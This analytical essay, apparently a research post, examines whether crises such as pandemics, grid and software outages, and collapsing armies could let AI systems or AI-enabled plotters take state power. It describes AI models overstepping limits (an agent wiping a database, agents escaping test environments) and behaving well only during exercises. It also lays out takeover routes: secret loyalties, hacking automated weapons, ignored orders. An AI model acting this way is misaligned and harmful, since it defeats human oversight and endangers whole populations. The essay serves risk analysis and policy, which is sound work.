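Soldiers took power in several countries during the pandemic. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) examines all eleven coup attempts in Africa between August 2020 and November 2022, seven of which succeeded. The first was in Mali, where protesters complained about unemployment, which lockdowns had made worse, but also about corruption, a disputed election and the war against Islamist insurgents. On 18 August 2020, troops mutinied at a base near the capital and arrested the president.

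Chin and Kirkpatrick found little evidence that the virus, or anger about how governments handled it, directly triggered the coups. A recent history of coups distinguished these countries better. On average, their last attempt had been seven years earlier, compared with 27 years for African countries that avoided one. The pandemic may still have contributed indirectly by causing Africa's worst recession in half a century. Jonathan Powell, a political scientist who studies coups, gave more weight to this kind of effect. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reports his view that the pandemic played a role by straining resources. In none of these cases did an epidemic destroy an army.

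Rebels might also see an epidemic as a chance to attack a distracted government. *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict* (Mehrl and Thurner, 2021) tested this with weekly counts of battles from January 2018 to April 2020. The study compared changes in fighting in countries the virus had reached with changes during the same weeks in countries it had not. It found no effect worldwide. However, lockdowns in the Middle East were followed by about 20 more battles per country each week, while fighting fell in Southeast Asia and the Caucasus after the first cases.

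The closest case to a challenger using the epidemic was in Yemen. In April 2020 the Southern Transitional Council, a separatist movement, declared self-rule in the territory it held, citing the government's failure to prepare for the virus. But the council already had its own forces, and Yemen had been at war for years. The council dropped the declaration three months later. Mehrl and Thurner's data end in April 2020, so they don't cover conflict later in the pandemic.

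### Influenza and the empires that fell in 1918

COVID-19 mostly killed older people, who rarely serve in armies. The influenza of 1918 killed many young adults, and its deadliest wave began only weeks before the German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies fell. About 50 million people died in eighteen months, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (Phillips 2014). Of modern epidemics, this one is the most likely to have brought down a state, but historians usually attribute the fall of the two monarchies to the war.

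*Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* claims that Germany's offensive in France failed because about half a million soldiers caught influenza in June 1918. Erich Ludendorff, who jointly commanded the German army, recalled hearing every morning how many men were sick and how weak the units were. But Ludendorff had a motive to blame something other than his own plans, and the first two German attacks had already stalled by the end of April.

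The order of events helps separate the effects of the war from those of influenza. The Russian monarchy and the Provisional Government both fell in 1917, before the pandemic began. In Germany, the army was retreating by August 1918, and its leaders asked for an armistice at the end of September, when the deadly second wave had only just started to spread. Germany had therefore lost the war before most of the influenza deaths occurred, although its revolution came near the height of the epidemic.

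Comparing countries also helps, because influenza struck winners, losers and neutrals alike. The army figures below come from *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War* (Wever and van Bergen, 2014).

| | Influenza | Position in the war, autumn 1918 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% of the army fell ill, the highest rate of any army | Winning | Government stayed in control |
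| Britain | 313,000 cases among its troops in France | Winning | Government stayed in control |
| Germany | Over 700,000 cases in the army | Losing | Monarchy fell |
| Spain | Severe epidemic | Neutral | Monarchy survived |
| India | Probably more deaths than in any other country | Under British rule, on the winning side | British rule survived |

India is the most telling case because the army there still obeyed orders after an extremely deadly influenza epidemic and amid widespread anger. Some historians put India's death toll above 16 million, according to Spartacus Educational's *Influenzia in the First World War*. Mass protests against British rule followed in the spring of 1919. In Amritsar that April, a British general ordered Indian and Gurkha soldiers to fire on an unarmed crowd, and they obeyed, killing at least 379 people.

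So influenza was not enough to bring down a state by itself, but it could still have hastened the collapse of one that was losing a war. To test that, historians could compare units within the German or Austro-Hungarian army, checking whether those with the most influenza had more desertions and mutinies than others with similar casualties and rations. The records would make this difficult. The National Interest's *Coronavirus Is A Killer* notes that wartime censors suppressed many of the figures, and that influenza in Germany coincided with hunger from the British blockade. Hunger might have caused both illness and mutiny in a badly fed unit. Engelsberg Ideas' *Counting the cost of the 1918-19 pandemic* says few people have asked whether the disease promoted revolution or slowed it.

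### What changes if the challenger cannot fall ill

Human rebels catch the same diseases as the soldiers they hope to defeat, and an epidemic makes it dangerous for them to meet, travel and recruit. An epidemic would give one side an advantage if it struck only the other, as smallpox largely did in the Spanish conquests of the Americas. Disease doesn't infect software, so an AI system would keep working while its human opponents fell ill. The fear of crowds that protected governments in 2020 would not hold it back either. AI could also make a severe epidemic more likely by helping someone make a pathogen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urges the US government to prepare for this threat.

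This advantage would last only as long as people kept the machines running. Suppose a power station needs at least eight of its ten trained operators. If each has a 5% chance of being absent, enough of them will turn up 99% of the time. If the chance of absence is 20%, that falls to 68%, and at 40% it falls to 17%. In a real epidemic, colleagues infect one another, so a whole shift might be absent at once. The same arithmetic applies to a police command centre. An epidemic bad enough to stop a state from using force would therefore probably also cut the power to many data centres. During COVID-19, armies and electricity grids both kept working.

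The army might fail before the grid, because soldiers live close together. Wever and van Bergen report that at one American training camp in 1918, 26.7% of a regiment fell ill when each man had 45 square feet of floor space, compared with 2.5% of a regiment with 78.5 square feet per man. This suggests that a government with some warning could reduce infections simply by spreading its troops out.

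Automation could help machines keep running through a pandemic that leaves many people unable to work. The fewer workers a power station or data centre needs on site, the easier it is to keep a healthy crew there. Governments short of staff might also hand urgent work to AI systems within weeks, with little time to check them, and keep using them after people recovered. Some automated systems would help the state, though, because surveillance and automated weapons still under its control could keep working when soldiers and police fell ill.

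An epidemic may also weaken an army only briefly. The second wave of influenza lasted about eight weeks on the Western Front, and most soldiers who caught it survived. An AI system that relied on a similar wave would have to act before the sick soldiers returned to duty.

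## Failures and attacks caused by AI systems themselves

As companies and governments hand more of their work to AI, they add a new source of shocks to the wars, slumps and epidemics that would strain states anyway. AI systems can fail, and people can use them as weapons. A misaligned AI system might sabotage a country, but an accident or an ordinary crime could also disrupt one without anybody planning to take power.

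### Accidents, misuse and interacting machines

AI systems already cause small accidents. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They call such events "deviations" and don't count them as a loss of control, because people can contain them cheaply. Their threshold for loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a figure the US government has used for national emergencies.

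People can also misuse AI systems that work as intended. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, who it believed were working for the Chinese state, were using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers were spying, but similar skills would help someone who wanted to shut down a hospital or a water company.

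Automated systems can also cause trouble by interacting, even when none of them is faulty. On 6 May 2010 a large automated sell order set off rapid selling by other trading programs. American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes before recovering almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall by giving buyers time to return. Losses at a power grid or a hospital would be harder to reverse.

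### How a local failure could spread

In a *correlated failure*, many automated systems fail together because they share a design, a supplier or a trigger. Suppose 100 power companies each use an automated control system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one system fails per day, and the other companies can lend the affected company staff and electricity. The chance that ten or more systems fail on the same day is less than one in ten million.

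Now suppose all 100 companies use the same system, so if one fails, they all do. On 99 days out of 100 nothing goes wrong, but on the other day every company fails and none can help the others. The average number of failures is the same as before. A country that relied on shared systems could therefore go for months without trouble and still be in much greater danger.

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes how failures could spread during a crisis. The steps below follow that account, with an invented heatwave as the example:

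1. A local shock occurs. Record heat pushes demand for electricity above anything in the data used to train the grid's control systems.
2. Some systems fail because they are outside the conditions they were trained for. The control systems misjudge demand and leave several cities without power.
3. Those failures create strange conditions for other systems. Payment, delivery and hospital systems receive missing or unusual data, and some of them fail too.
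4. Frightened people make things worse. They hoard fuel and cash, and some essential workers stay at home with their families.
5. Recovery fails. Too few people can run the services by hand, so the country has to rely on automated systems that are already behaving unpredictably.

The total number of failures depends largely on how many others each failure causes. If each failed system brings down 0.5 others on average, one initial failure leads to two in total, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or more the failures could continue until few working systems are left. A crisis is dangerous partly because it can both start the first failures and raise this average.

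In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano stood by "total collapse of society" as a basically accurate description of where such a process could end. That claim is much stronger than the claim that failures can spread. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between the failure that starts a disaster, the disaster's spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover from it. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

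Failures can spread even in ordinary technology. In August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms in a control room in Ohio, so operators didn't realise that power lines were failing. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The evidence on panic is mixed. During a blackout in July 1977, when New York was in a deep financial crisis, people looted shops and started more than 1,000 fires. The city stayed mostly calm during the 2003 blackout. How people behave in an outage probably depends on how much anger and hardship there was beforehand.

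The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different doubt about Christiano's scenario. He argued that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to prevent one. He compared them to world leaders: the world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make it likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without any strong agreement among themselves. Ngo's objection also applies only to systems that seek influence, and it doesn't rule out failures caused by a shared bug.

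### The outages of 2024 and 2025

Two recent outages show how far failures can spread in practice. AI caused neither of them, and neither threatened a government.

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st item of data when it had received only 20, and this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days.

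Failures can cascade between systems that don't share a supplier, as in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. When the voltage in Spain's grid rose too high, some power stations automatically disconnected, which pushed the voltage up further and made others disconnect. Within seconds, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. A Spanish government inquiry found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day, and that some power stations had not done what the rules required. Engineers restarted the system with hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco.

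| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Iberian blackout, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faulty update to security software | Excess voltage, then a chain of disconnections |
| Scale | About 8.5 million computers worldwide | Nearly 60 million people |
| Recovery | Over 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows machines online within six days | Main grids working again within about 16 hours |
| Estimated cost | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft | About €1.6 billion in Spain |
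| Political effect | A hearing in Congress, and lawsuits | Inquiries, and a dispute over blame |

Portugal's blackout came three weeks before a general election, in which the governing alliance gained seats. Both outages cost more than the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use as the threshold for a national emergency, so a failure can be that costly and still have almost no effect on a government's hold on power.

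These outages are only limited evidence of how a worse one would unfold. Both happened in peacetime, in countries with working institutions and many people who knew how to repair the damage. In Christiano's scenario, society has lost much of its ability to make such repairs.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues describe a society in a "state of vulnerability", where an AI system could cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error in a system whose goals are not the problem. People might create this condition by giving AI too much control for commercial or military reasons, or an AI system might create it by getting around its limits.

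In "state of vulnerability", "state" means a condition, while in "window of state weakness" it means a government. A window of state weakness is temporary, but a state of vulnerability can last for decades, even in a rich country with a loyal army. Russia was in a window of state weakness in October 1917, although it had no computers. A stable country that let AI run its power grid could be in a state of vulnerability while its police and soldiers were still able to defeat an armed group. A malfunction there would open a window of state weakness only if it stopped them from doing so.

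Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a society could remain in this condition without ever suffering a loss of control, because even a well-aligned system might malfunction. Whether they are right depends on how the risk changes over time. A 1% chance of disaster every year compounds to about 63% over a century. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves each year as engineers learn from smaller failures, the total stays below 2%. A steady decline would be hard to achieve, because the risk changes whenever someone upgrades a system or gives it a new job.

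### What a long blackout would cost

Stix and colleagues estimated the economic damage in twelve published loss-of-control scenarios in order to compare them. In one, by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, AI systems manage electricity grids but optimise for the wrong target. They balance supply and demand by cutting customers off for longer and longer, and some of the systems eventually block human operators from taking back control.

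The estimate assumes that 5–15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. It then multiplies the missing electricity by a standard measure of what an outage costs customers.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Electricity not delivered | 82 million megawatt-hours | 246 million megawatt-hours |
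| Cost per megawatt-hour | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The two totals average about $2.26 trillion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* mistakenly gives the low total as $0.82 billion. The correct figure, which the published average uses, is $820 billion (82 million times $10,000).

The assumptions are more doubtful than the arithmetic. The cost per megawatt-hour is based on outages lasting 8 to 16 hours, and the Iberian blackout suggests it is reasonable for outages of that length. Spain was using about 25 gigawatts when the power failed. If supply fell short by half that amount on average over 16 hours, customers went without 200,000 megawatt-hours. Dividing the €1.6 billion cost by that amount gives about €8,000 per megawatt-hour, fairly close to the lower price in the table.

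Over three months, the true cost per megawatt-hour could be lower, because companies would buy generators and move work to the hours when they had power, or higher, if hospitals ran out of fuel and water systems failed. The method also assigns the same cost to every missing megawatt-hour. Cutting everyone off for two or three hours a day could leave as much demand unmet as blacking out a tenth of the country completely, but the complete blackout would make governing far harder.

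A loss of $2.26 trillion is a little under 5% of what the United States and the European Union together produce in a year. A loss that large would mean a severe recession, though one much smaller than the fall in American output between 1929 and 1933, which the US government survived.

South Africa is a rough test of how months of rationed electricity affect a state. Its power company made planned cuts on most days of 2023, often for several hours at a time. In May 2024 voters punished the governing African National Congress, which lost its parliamentary majority for the first time since the end of apartheid and formed a coalition with its opponents. The police and the army kept obeying the government.

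Stix and colleagues use Hurricane Maria, which caused a severe blackout in Puerto Rico in 2017, to estimate the cost of a cyber-defence system locking people out of hospitals, ports and other services. The hurricane did damage equal to 87% of the island's yearly output. They apply that percentage to the yearly output of the United States to get their upper estimate of $25.4 trillion. This is probably too high, because much of Maria's damage was to buildings and power lines, which a computer failure would mostly leave intact.

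Some Puerto Ricans waited almost a year for electricity, and researchers estimated that the hurricane caused nearly 3,000 deaths. Mass protests forced the governor to resign in 2019, after leaked messages added to anger about corruption and the response to the disaster. The island's supreme court settled the dispute over who would succeed him. Puerto Rico is an imperfect guide to a national collapse because, as a US territory, it could rely on an intact federal government for money and troops. The United States would have no larger government to rely on if it lost power for months.

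### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Developers test agents in closed environments so that dangerous behaviour can't affect anyone outside.

The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this kind of testing because it exempts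 research.

Stix and colleagues had suggested that an advanced AI system might exploit security flaws to reach resources that people never meant it to have, and the disclosures make this possibility more concrete. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access its task requires. The incidents show that such limits can fail even at leading AI companies, which have strong reasons to enforce them.

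Disabling a country's essential services is much harder than hacking another computer, and keeping control of them while engineers try to take them back is harder still. But companies can only disclose the incidents they noticed, so we can't tell from their disclosures how often agents get out.

### Whether automation makes a country more fragile

A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, so a flaw in one model could affect banks, hospitals and ministries on the same day. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about institutions that share models or infrastructure. A spare system helps less if it has the same design. In October 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud service had a failure of about 15 hours in its Virginia region. Three copies of an automated program were maintaining the network addresses of a key database, so that the work could continue if one failed. One copy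 ran late and replaced new settings with old ones. Another then deleted the old settings, which left the database with no address until engineers repaired it by hand.

People may also lose the skills they would need if machines failed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When these doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

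However, organisations often cope with computer failures better than their dependence on computers would suggest. During the CrowdStrike outage, hospitals used paper records and some airports wrote boarding passes by hand. The outage largely spared China, where few organisations used CrowdStrike's software. Rival countries that use different technology are less likely to have major computer failures at the same time, but if only one does, the other might be tempted to take advantage.

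AI can also strengthen defences. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. Fixing flaws that quickly gives attackers much less time to use them.

Fast repairs also carry a risk. CrowdStrike's program was a defence against hackers, and the company sent updates to all its customers at once to protect them against new attacks. It has since begun releasing updates in stages, which gives attackers slightly more time but limits the damage from a bad update.

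For now, the case for resilience is stronger, because most essential services still employ people who can keep them going without AI. That could change without any obvious warning. In Christiano's account, people fix small failures while their dependence on AI keeps growing, so a good record with small failures is weak evidence that they could handle a large one. Governments could get better evidence by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to occasionally run for a day without their AI systems, and measuring how well they manage.

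### From an outage to a broken army

Even in a long outage, an army has its own generators, fuel stores and radios. Its soldiers can also do relief work that most people welcome, as thousands of American troops did when they delivered food and water in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Soldiers are more likely to desert when they lose their pay or supplies, or when they blame the government for their families' losses, as in Afghanistan and Albania. An outage could also lead to desertions if it stopped wages and deliveries to the army for months, but a government that still had its staff records could pay its soldiers in cash.

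Outages cause quarrels among powerful people. After the Iberian blackout, the Spanish government and the electricity companies blamed each other, but they argued through inquiries and regulators, and no one involved questioned who should command the police. In Russia in August 1917, by contrast, a general rebelled against the prime minister.

The Kornilov affair does suggest how an outage could do more political damage. It grew out of a muddled exchange of messages between two men who already distrusted each other. If communications failed during a disputed election or an attempted coup, leaders might make similar mistakes about who was loyal to them.

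Governments might also mistake an accident for an attack. Spanish officials could not at first rule out sabotage as the cause of the blackout, and a judge opened an investigation into a possible cyberattack. Investigators later found no evidence of one. Spain was at peace and could wait for the answer. A government already in a confrontation with another nuclear power might feel it had to respond within hours, which could start a war far more damaging to the state than the blackout itself.

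An outage alone therefore falls far short of a split among elites or the disintegration of the army. A failure in the army's own automated systems would come much closer, because a government could then lose the ability to use force even if every soldier stayed loyal.

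## What the collapse of an army means when weapons are automated

The Bolsheviks could take Petrograd because most of the garrison would not fight for the government, and Kabul and Damascus also fell when soldiers gave up. A state with automated weapons might still be able to use force after its soldiers deserted, and it might lose that ability even if they all stayed loyal.

### How automated armed forces are in 2026

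Armed forces still consist mainly of people. The United States has about 1.3 million on active duty and is only now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to run autonomous weapons on a large scale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was struggling to buy and deploy cheap drones in large numbers. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In early December it had no permanent commander, and the armed services were still creating career paths for people who work with robots. Hegseth expects the military both to equip soldiers with AI and to use autonomous systems in their place, according to *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden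 Dome in Defense Plan* (GovCIO).

The Pentagon classifies these weapons by what the operator decides, according to the official definitions in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as a homing missile does. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, and it still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that covers both kinds, requires them to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves every shot. Russia already has a munition, the V2U, that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator (Tan, *The Pentagon’s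 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

Uncrewed weapons still need people to operate and support them. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including those who repaired it and studied its video. Small attack drones in Ukraine need far fewer, often a team of three or four. But a team usually flies one drone at a time, so a large drone force still needs thousands of people. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers without infantry, using only drones and ground robots that people controlled from a distance.

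An army with today's drones could still collapse as armies have in the past, because pilots can refuse to fly and mechanics can go home. That would change only if software made most of the decisions and machines did much more of the maintenance.

### What soldiers do that machines do not

The table compares human soldiers with a largely automated force of that future kind.

| | Human soldiers | Automated weapons |
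|---|---|---|
| Desertion | Leave when they expect to lose or their families need them | Cannot go home, though their remaining operators and mechanics can |
| Mutiny | Usually spreads from unit to unit over hours or days | A shared fault, a hack or a hidden goal could stop many at once |
| Fear | Makes soldiers flee, surrender or bargain | Has no effect, so they may keep fighting a lost battle |
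| Pay | Unpaid soldiers stop fighting or start looting | Need no wages, but suppliers and engineers do |
| Supply | Can go hungry for a while and improvise | Stop without power or ammunition, and sometimes without a data link |
| Unlawful orders | Some refuse and many obey | Obey or refuse according to their design and training |

The last row matters most for a government's hold on power. On 26 February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment in Petrograd fired on demonstrators. They talked about it overnight, and in the morning they killed their commander and began the mutiny that brought down the monarchy. Automated guns would probably have kept firing on demonstrators the next day.

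Soldiers' consciences have never been a dependable protection, as the shooting at Amritsar shows. In principle, a machine could do better than those soldiers if its designers made it refuse to fire on unarmed crowds and nobody could remove the rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, recommends that military AI systems refuse to take part in coups. It also explains why armed forces may not want this. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgment to its operators, and commanders may not trust a machine to overrule them. In a constitutional crisis, two leaders might each claim to be the lawful commander, and the machine would have to decide which was right.

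### How automation could save a state or break it

Armies often collapse because units surrender when they see others surrender. Suppose a government has ten garrisons, and each will surrender once three others have done so. Three surrenders are then enough to lose all ten. If machines hold six of the garrisons and fight regardless of what the others do, the same three surrenders lead only one more to surrender, and the government keeps six. The government could also survive a few months without money for wages, which it could rarely do with a human army.

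Automated police would protect any government, including one that most of its people wanted to remove. Iran's government needed people who would shoot protesters in January 2026, but a government with automated police would not need them.

Machines would also make the state depend on whoever supplies and repairs them. An automated army might lose its strength if a war cut off its chips and spare parts, as the Afghan air force did without its foreign contractors. Stockpiles of both would give the government some time.

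The greater danger is a correlated failure, in which one flaw in shared control software disables most of a country's forces in a moment. Forethought thinks such shared flaws are likely if a single AI project designs most military systems and hurriedly reuses the same software. Unlike a mutiny, a software failure might be fixable within hours, but only if engineers still had access to the machines.

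A government in that position would also struggle to find replacements. The German government found volunteers quickly in January 1919 because millions of trained soldiers had just come home from the war. A country that had relied on machines for twenty years would have far fewer trained people to call on.

An enemy might do damage through an army's autonomous weapons without taking command of them. In a June letter to the Pentagon, US senator Ruben Gallego warned against weakening the safeguards on such weapons. The current rules require that they operate within a limited area, resist manipulation, and allow people to shut them down. Gallego (2026) argued that foreign powers might trick hastily introduced weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops, so that allies would close their bases to American forces.

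### Forethought's three routes to a coup

Forethought's report is about people who might use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. The report describes three ways AI could remove this limit on a dictator's power.

AI systems with *singular loyalty* openly obey one leader. A president might make the plausible argument that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. If the designers never settled whether the law or the president comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order.

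With *secret loyalty*, the systems appear to serve the state but actually serve someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company. If AI systems had replaced most of the company's researchers, the chief executive could tell these systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after that. The military might eventually buy weapons designed by these systems, and its inspectors would be looking for something that had entered the software years earlier. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a signal appears, though Forethought describes today's deceptions as basic and easy to discover.

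*Exclusive access* means that a few people control AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to hack the state's automated weapons, disabling some and taking over others. They could also design and build a robot army in secret, or use the AI's advice to plan an ordinary coup.

All three depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as hacking and weapons design. Most also depend on armed forces that have already automated, as the table shows.

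| Route | What the plotters need beforehand | What a crisis would add |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Automated forces that put one leader above the law | Could rush such forces into service with few safeguards |
| Secret loyalty | Automated forces whose hidden allegiance has passed inspection | Could weaken inspections, but the order to act could come at any time |
| Exclusive access, by hacking | Automated forces in service, and a large lead in hacking | Could lead to hasty software with shared flaws |
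| Exclusive access, by a secret build-up | Automated factories and a large lead in weapons research | Little, because existing forces need not be automated or weak |
| Exclusive access, for an ordinary coup | Some human supporters, and much better advice than their opponents have | Unrest makes coups more likely |

None of these routes strictly requires a crisis, and none requires the army to have collapsed. A crisis matters mainly because governments in a hurry take risks with what they deploy. The danger could outlast the crisis. A country might put poorly tested weapons into service during a war, win it, and face a coup several years later, when the state looked healthy.

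A misaligned AI system could take the plotter's place in most of these routes. Forethought mentions a mixed case, in which people stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims. After the coup succeeds, the systems take power from the people who launched it.

### When a few battalions are enough

Forethought argues that plotters would not need to control a whole automated army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions (usually several hundred soldiers each) when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. In May 1961, Park Chung-hee took Seoul with about 3,600 of South Korea's roughly 600,000 soldiers, or 0.6%. President Yun Posun refused to send other troops against them.

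Park's soldiers did not have to defeat the other 99.4%, who stayed out. Soldiers often stay out of a coup because they don't want to kill their comrades or join the losing side. Neither reason would hold back machines. If a lawful commander ordered them to stop a coup, they would attack, so a coup by a few automated battalions might quickly fail.

The historical record may therefore make small automated coups look easier than they would be. Plotters would also have to block the lawful commander's orders or disable the machines they didn't control. That would be much harder if the military had several separate command systems than if one system controlled everything.

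### Orders that nobody carries out

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a bloodless takeover without a coup leader or a battle. Automated forces ignore an order, and military leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on similar machines and fails too.

Automated weapons could stop obeying orders in peacetime, without the kind of warnings that the Russian police gave before February 1917. A machine that will disobey next year may look exactly like one that won't. Regular exercises would reveal ordinary faults, but they would be of little use if the system could distinguish them from real orders and behaved well only during exercises.

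In the discussion below the essay, Christiano says that people would probably lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because AI systems have easier ways to take control than winning an open war. One such way is to ignore a government's orders. Its leaders would still have their titles and offices, so other governments might not immediately realise that anything had changed.

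The example is far from the situation in 2026, when people still load, fuel and switch on most weapons. If a drone force ignored an order today, its crews could stop launching drones. The danger would grow as machines took over those jobs, and a government could limit it by keeping enough human troops to shut down its machines by force.

### The Mamluks in Egypt in 1250

Armed servants have taken a state from their ruler before. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, many of them Turkic, and trained them as elite soldiers known as *mamluks*, or "owned" men. The boys had no relatives or tribe nearby, so rulers expected them to be more loyal than local allies. After the boys had trained for many years, the ruler freed them and gave them income from land. The land returned to the state when they died, and their sons, who were born free, normally could not become mamluks.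 These rules were meant to stop mamluks from building hereditary power.

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, distrusted his relatives and bought about a thousand mamluks, whom he housed on an island in the Nile. In June 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt with a crusading army. The sultan died that November, while the crusaders were advancing. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death and ran the government with senior commanders until his son Turanshah arrived. In February 1250 the mamluks played the main part in defeating the crusaders at Mansura, and by April Louis was a prisoner.

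Turanshah then gave important posts to his own followers and threatened his father's commanders. On 2 May a group of mamluks killed him. They made Shajar al-Durr ruler but soon replaced her with one of their own commanders, with a child from the old dynasty as sultan in name. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

The mamluk takeover of Egypt is a difficult case for the argument that small groups need a weak state to take power. Egypt's army had not disintegrated, and its best soldiers had just won a war. The state was weak in its succession, because the mamluks had been loyal to the man who bought and promoted them, and that loyalty did not pass to his son. An automated army loyal to one leader could create the same problem when that leader died, unless its designers had specified whom it should obey next.

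The comparison with AI has limits. The mamluks feared for their positions and their lives, and they didn't need special training to want power. An AI system might have no such motive. Developers can also examine and change software, which Turanshah could not do with the mamluks' minds, though developers may miss what they are looking for. The mamluks could feed themselves and collect taxes, while machines in 2026 depend on people for electricity and repairs. On the other hand, copies of one AI system might act alike without communicating, whereas the mamluks had to trust one another to keep a plot secret.

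One famous takeover is weak evidence of how often such armies turned on their rulers. The Janissaries, an Ottoman corps that began as slave soldiers, deposed Sultan Osman II in 1622, and he was soon killed. But they put another member of his family on the throne rather than taking the state for themselves.

### Who can switch the weapons off

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on control of military AI. It requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable, weaken or substantially change a system American forces rely on unless the government approves. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

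The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

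The new rule has mixed effects on the risk of a coup. Company leaders would find it harder to interfere openly with the army's weapons, but a secret loyalty would still be hidden from the government. The rule also removes a possible obstacle to a president who wanted to misuse the weapons. Forethought recommends contracts that limit how governments can use AI, because a leader can't rewrite such a contract alone. The White House instead tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. But it also wants AI from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends as a protection against secret loyalties.

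Many proposals aim to keep people in charge of the machines. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called in September 2025 for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. A US Senate committee has approved a draft law under which commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such rules would help against a machine that acted on its own, but less against a leader who had full control of an automated army. A law that assigns responsibility afterwards is unlikely to deter someone who expects to control the courts.

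Forethought proposes dividing control so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, orders might need approval from several senior officials, or a court might be able to block them. The Pentagon's plan for drones partly does the opposite by bringing scattered programmes under one four-star commander. That may make the weapons more useful in a war, but a plotter or a hostile AI system would have fewer people to get past.

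## Whether an AI system could turn a state's weakness into lasting control

Premise 3 concerns whether an AI system could keep power after taking it. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd within days but had to fight for years to keep Russia, and Béla Kun's government in Hungary lasted only 133 days. An AI system that had taken advantage of a crisis would still have to be in control a year or two later, after the government's supporters had regrouped, electricity had been restored and foreign states had decided how to respond.

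### What a vanguard has and an AI system lacks
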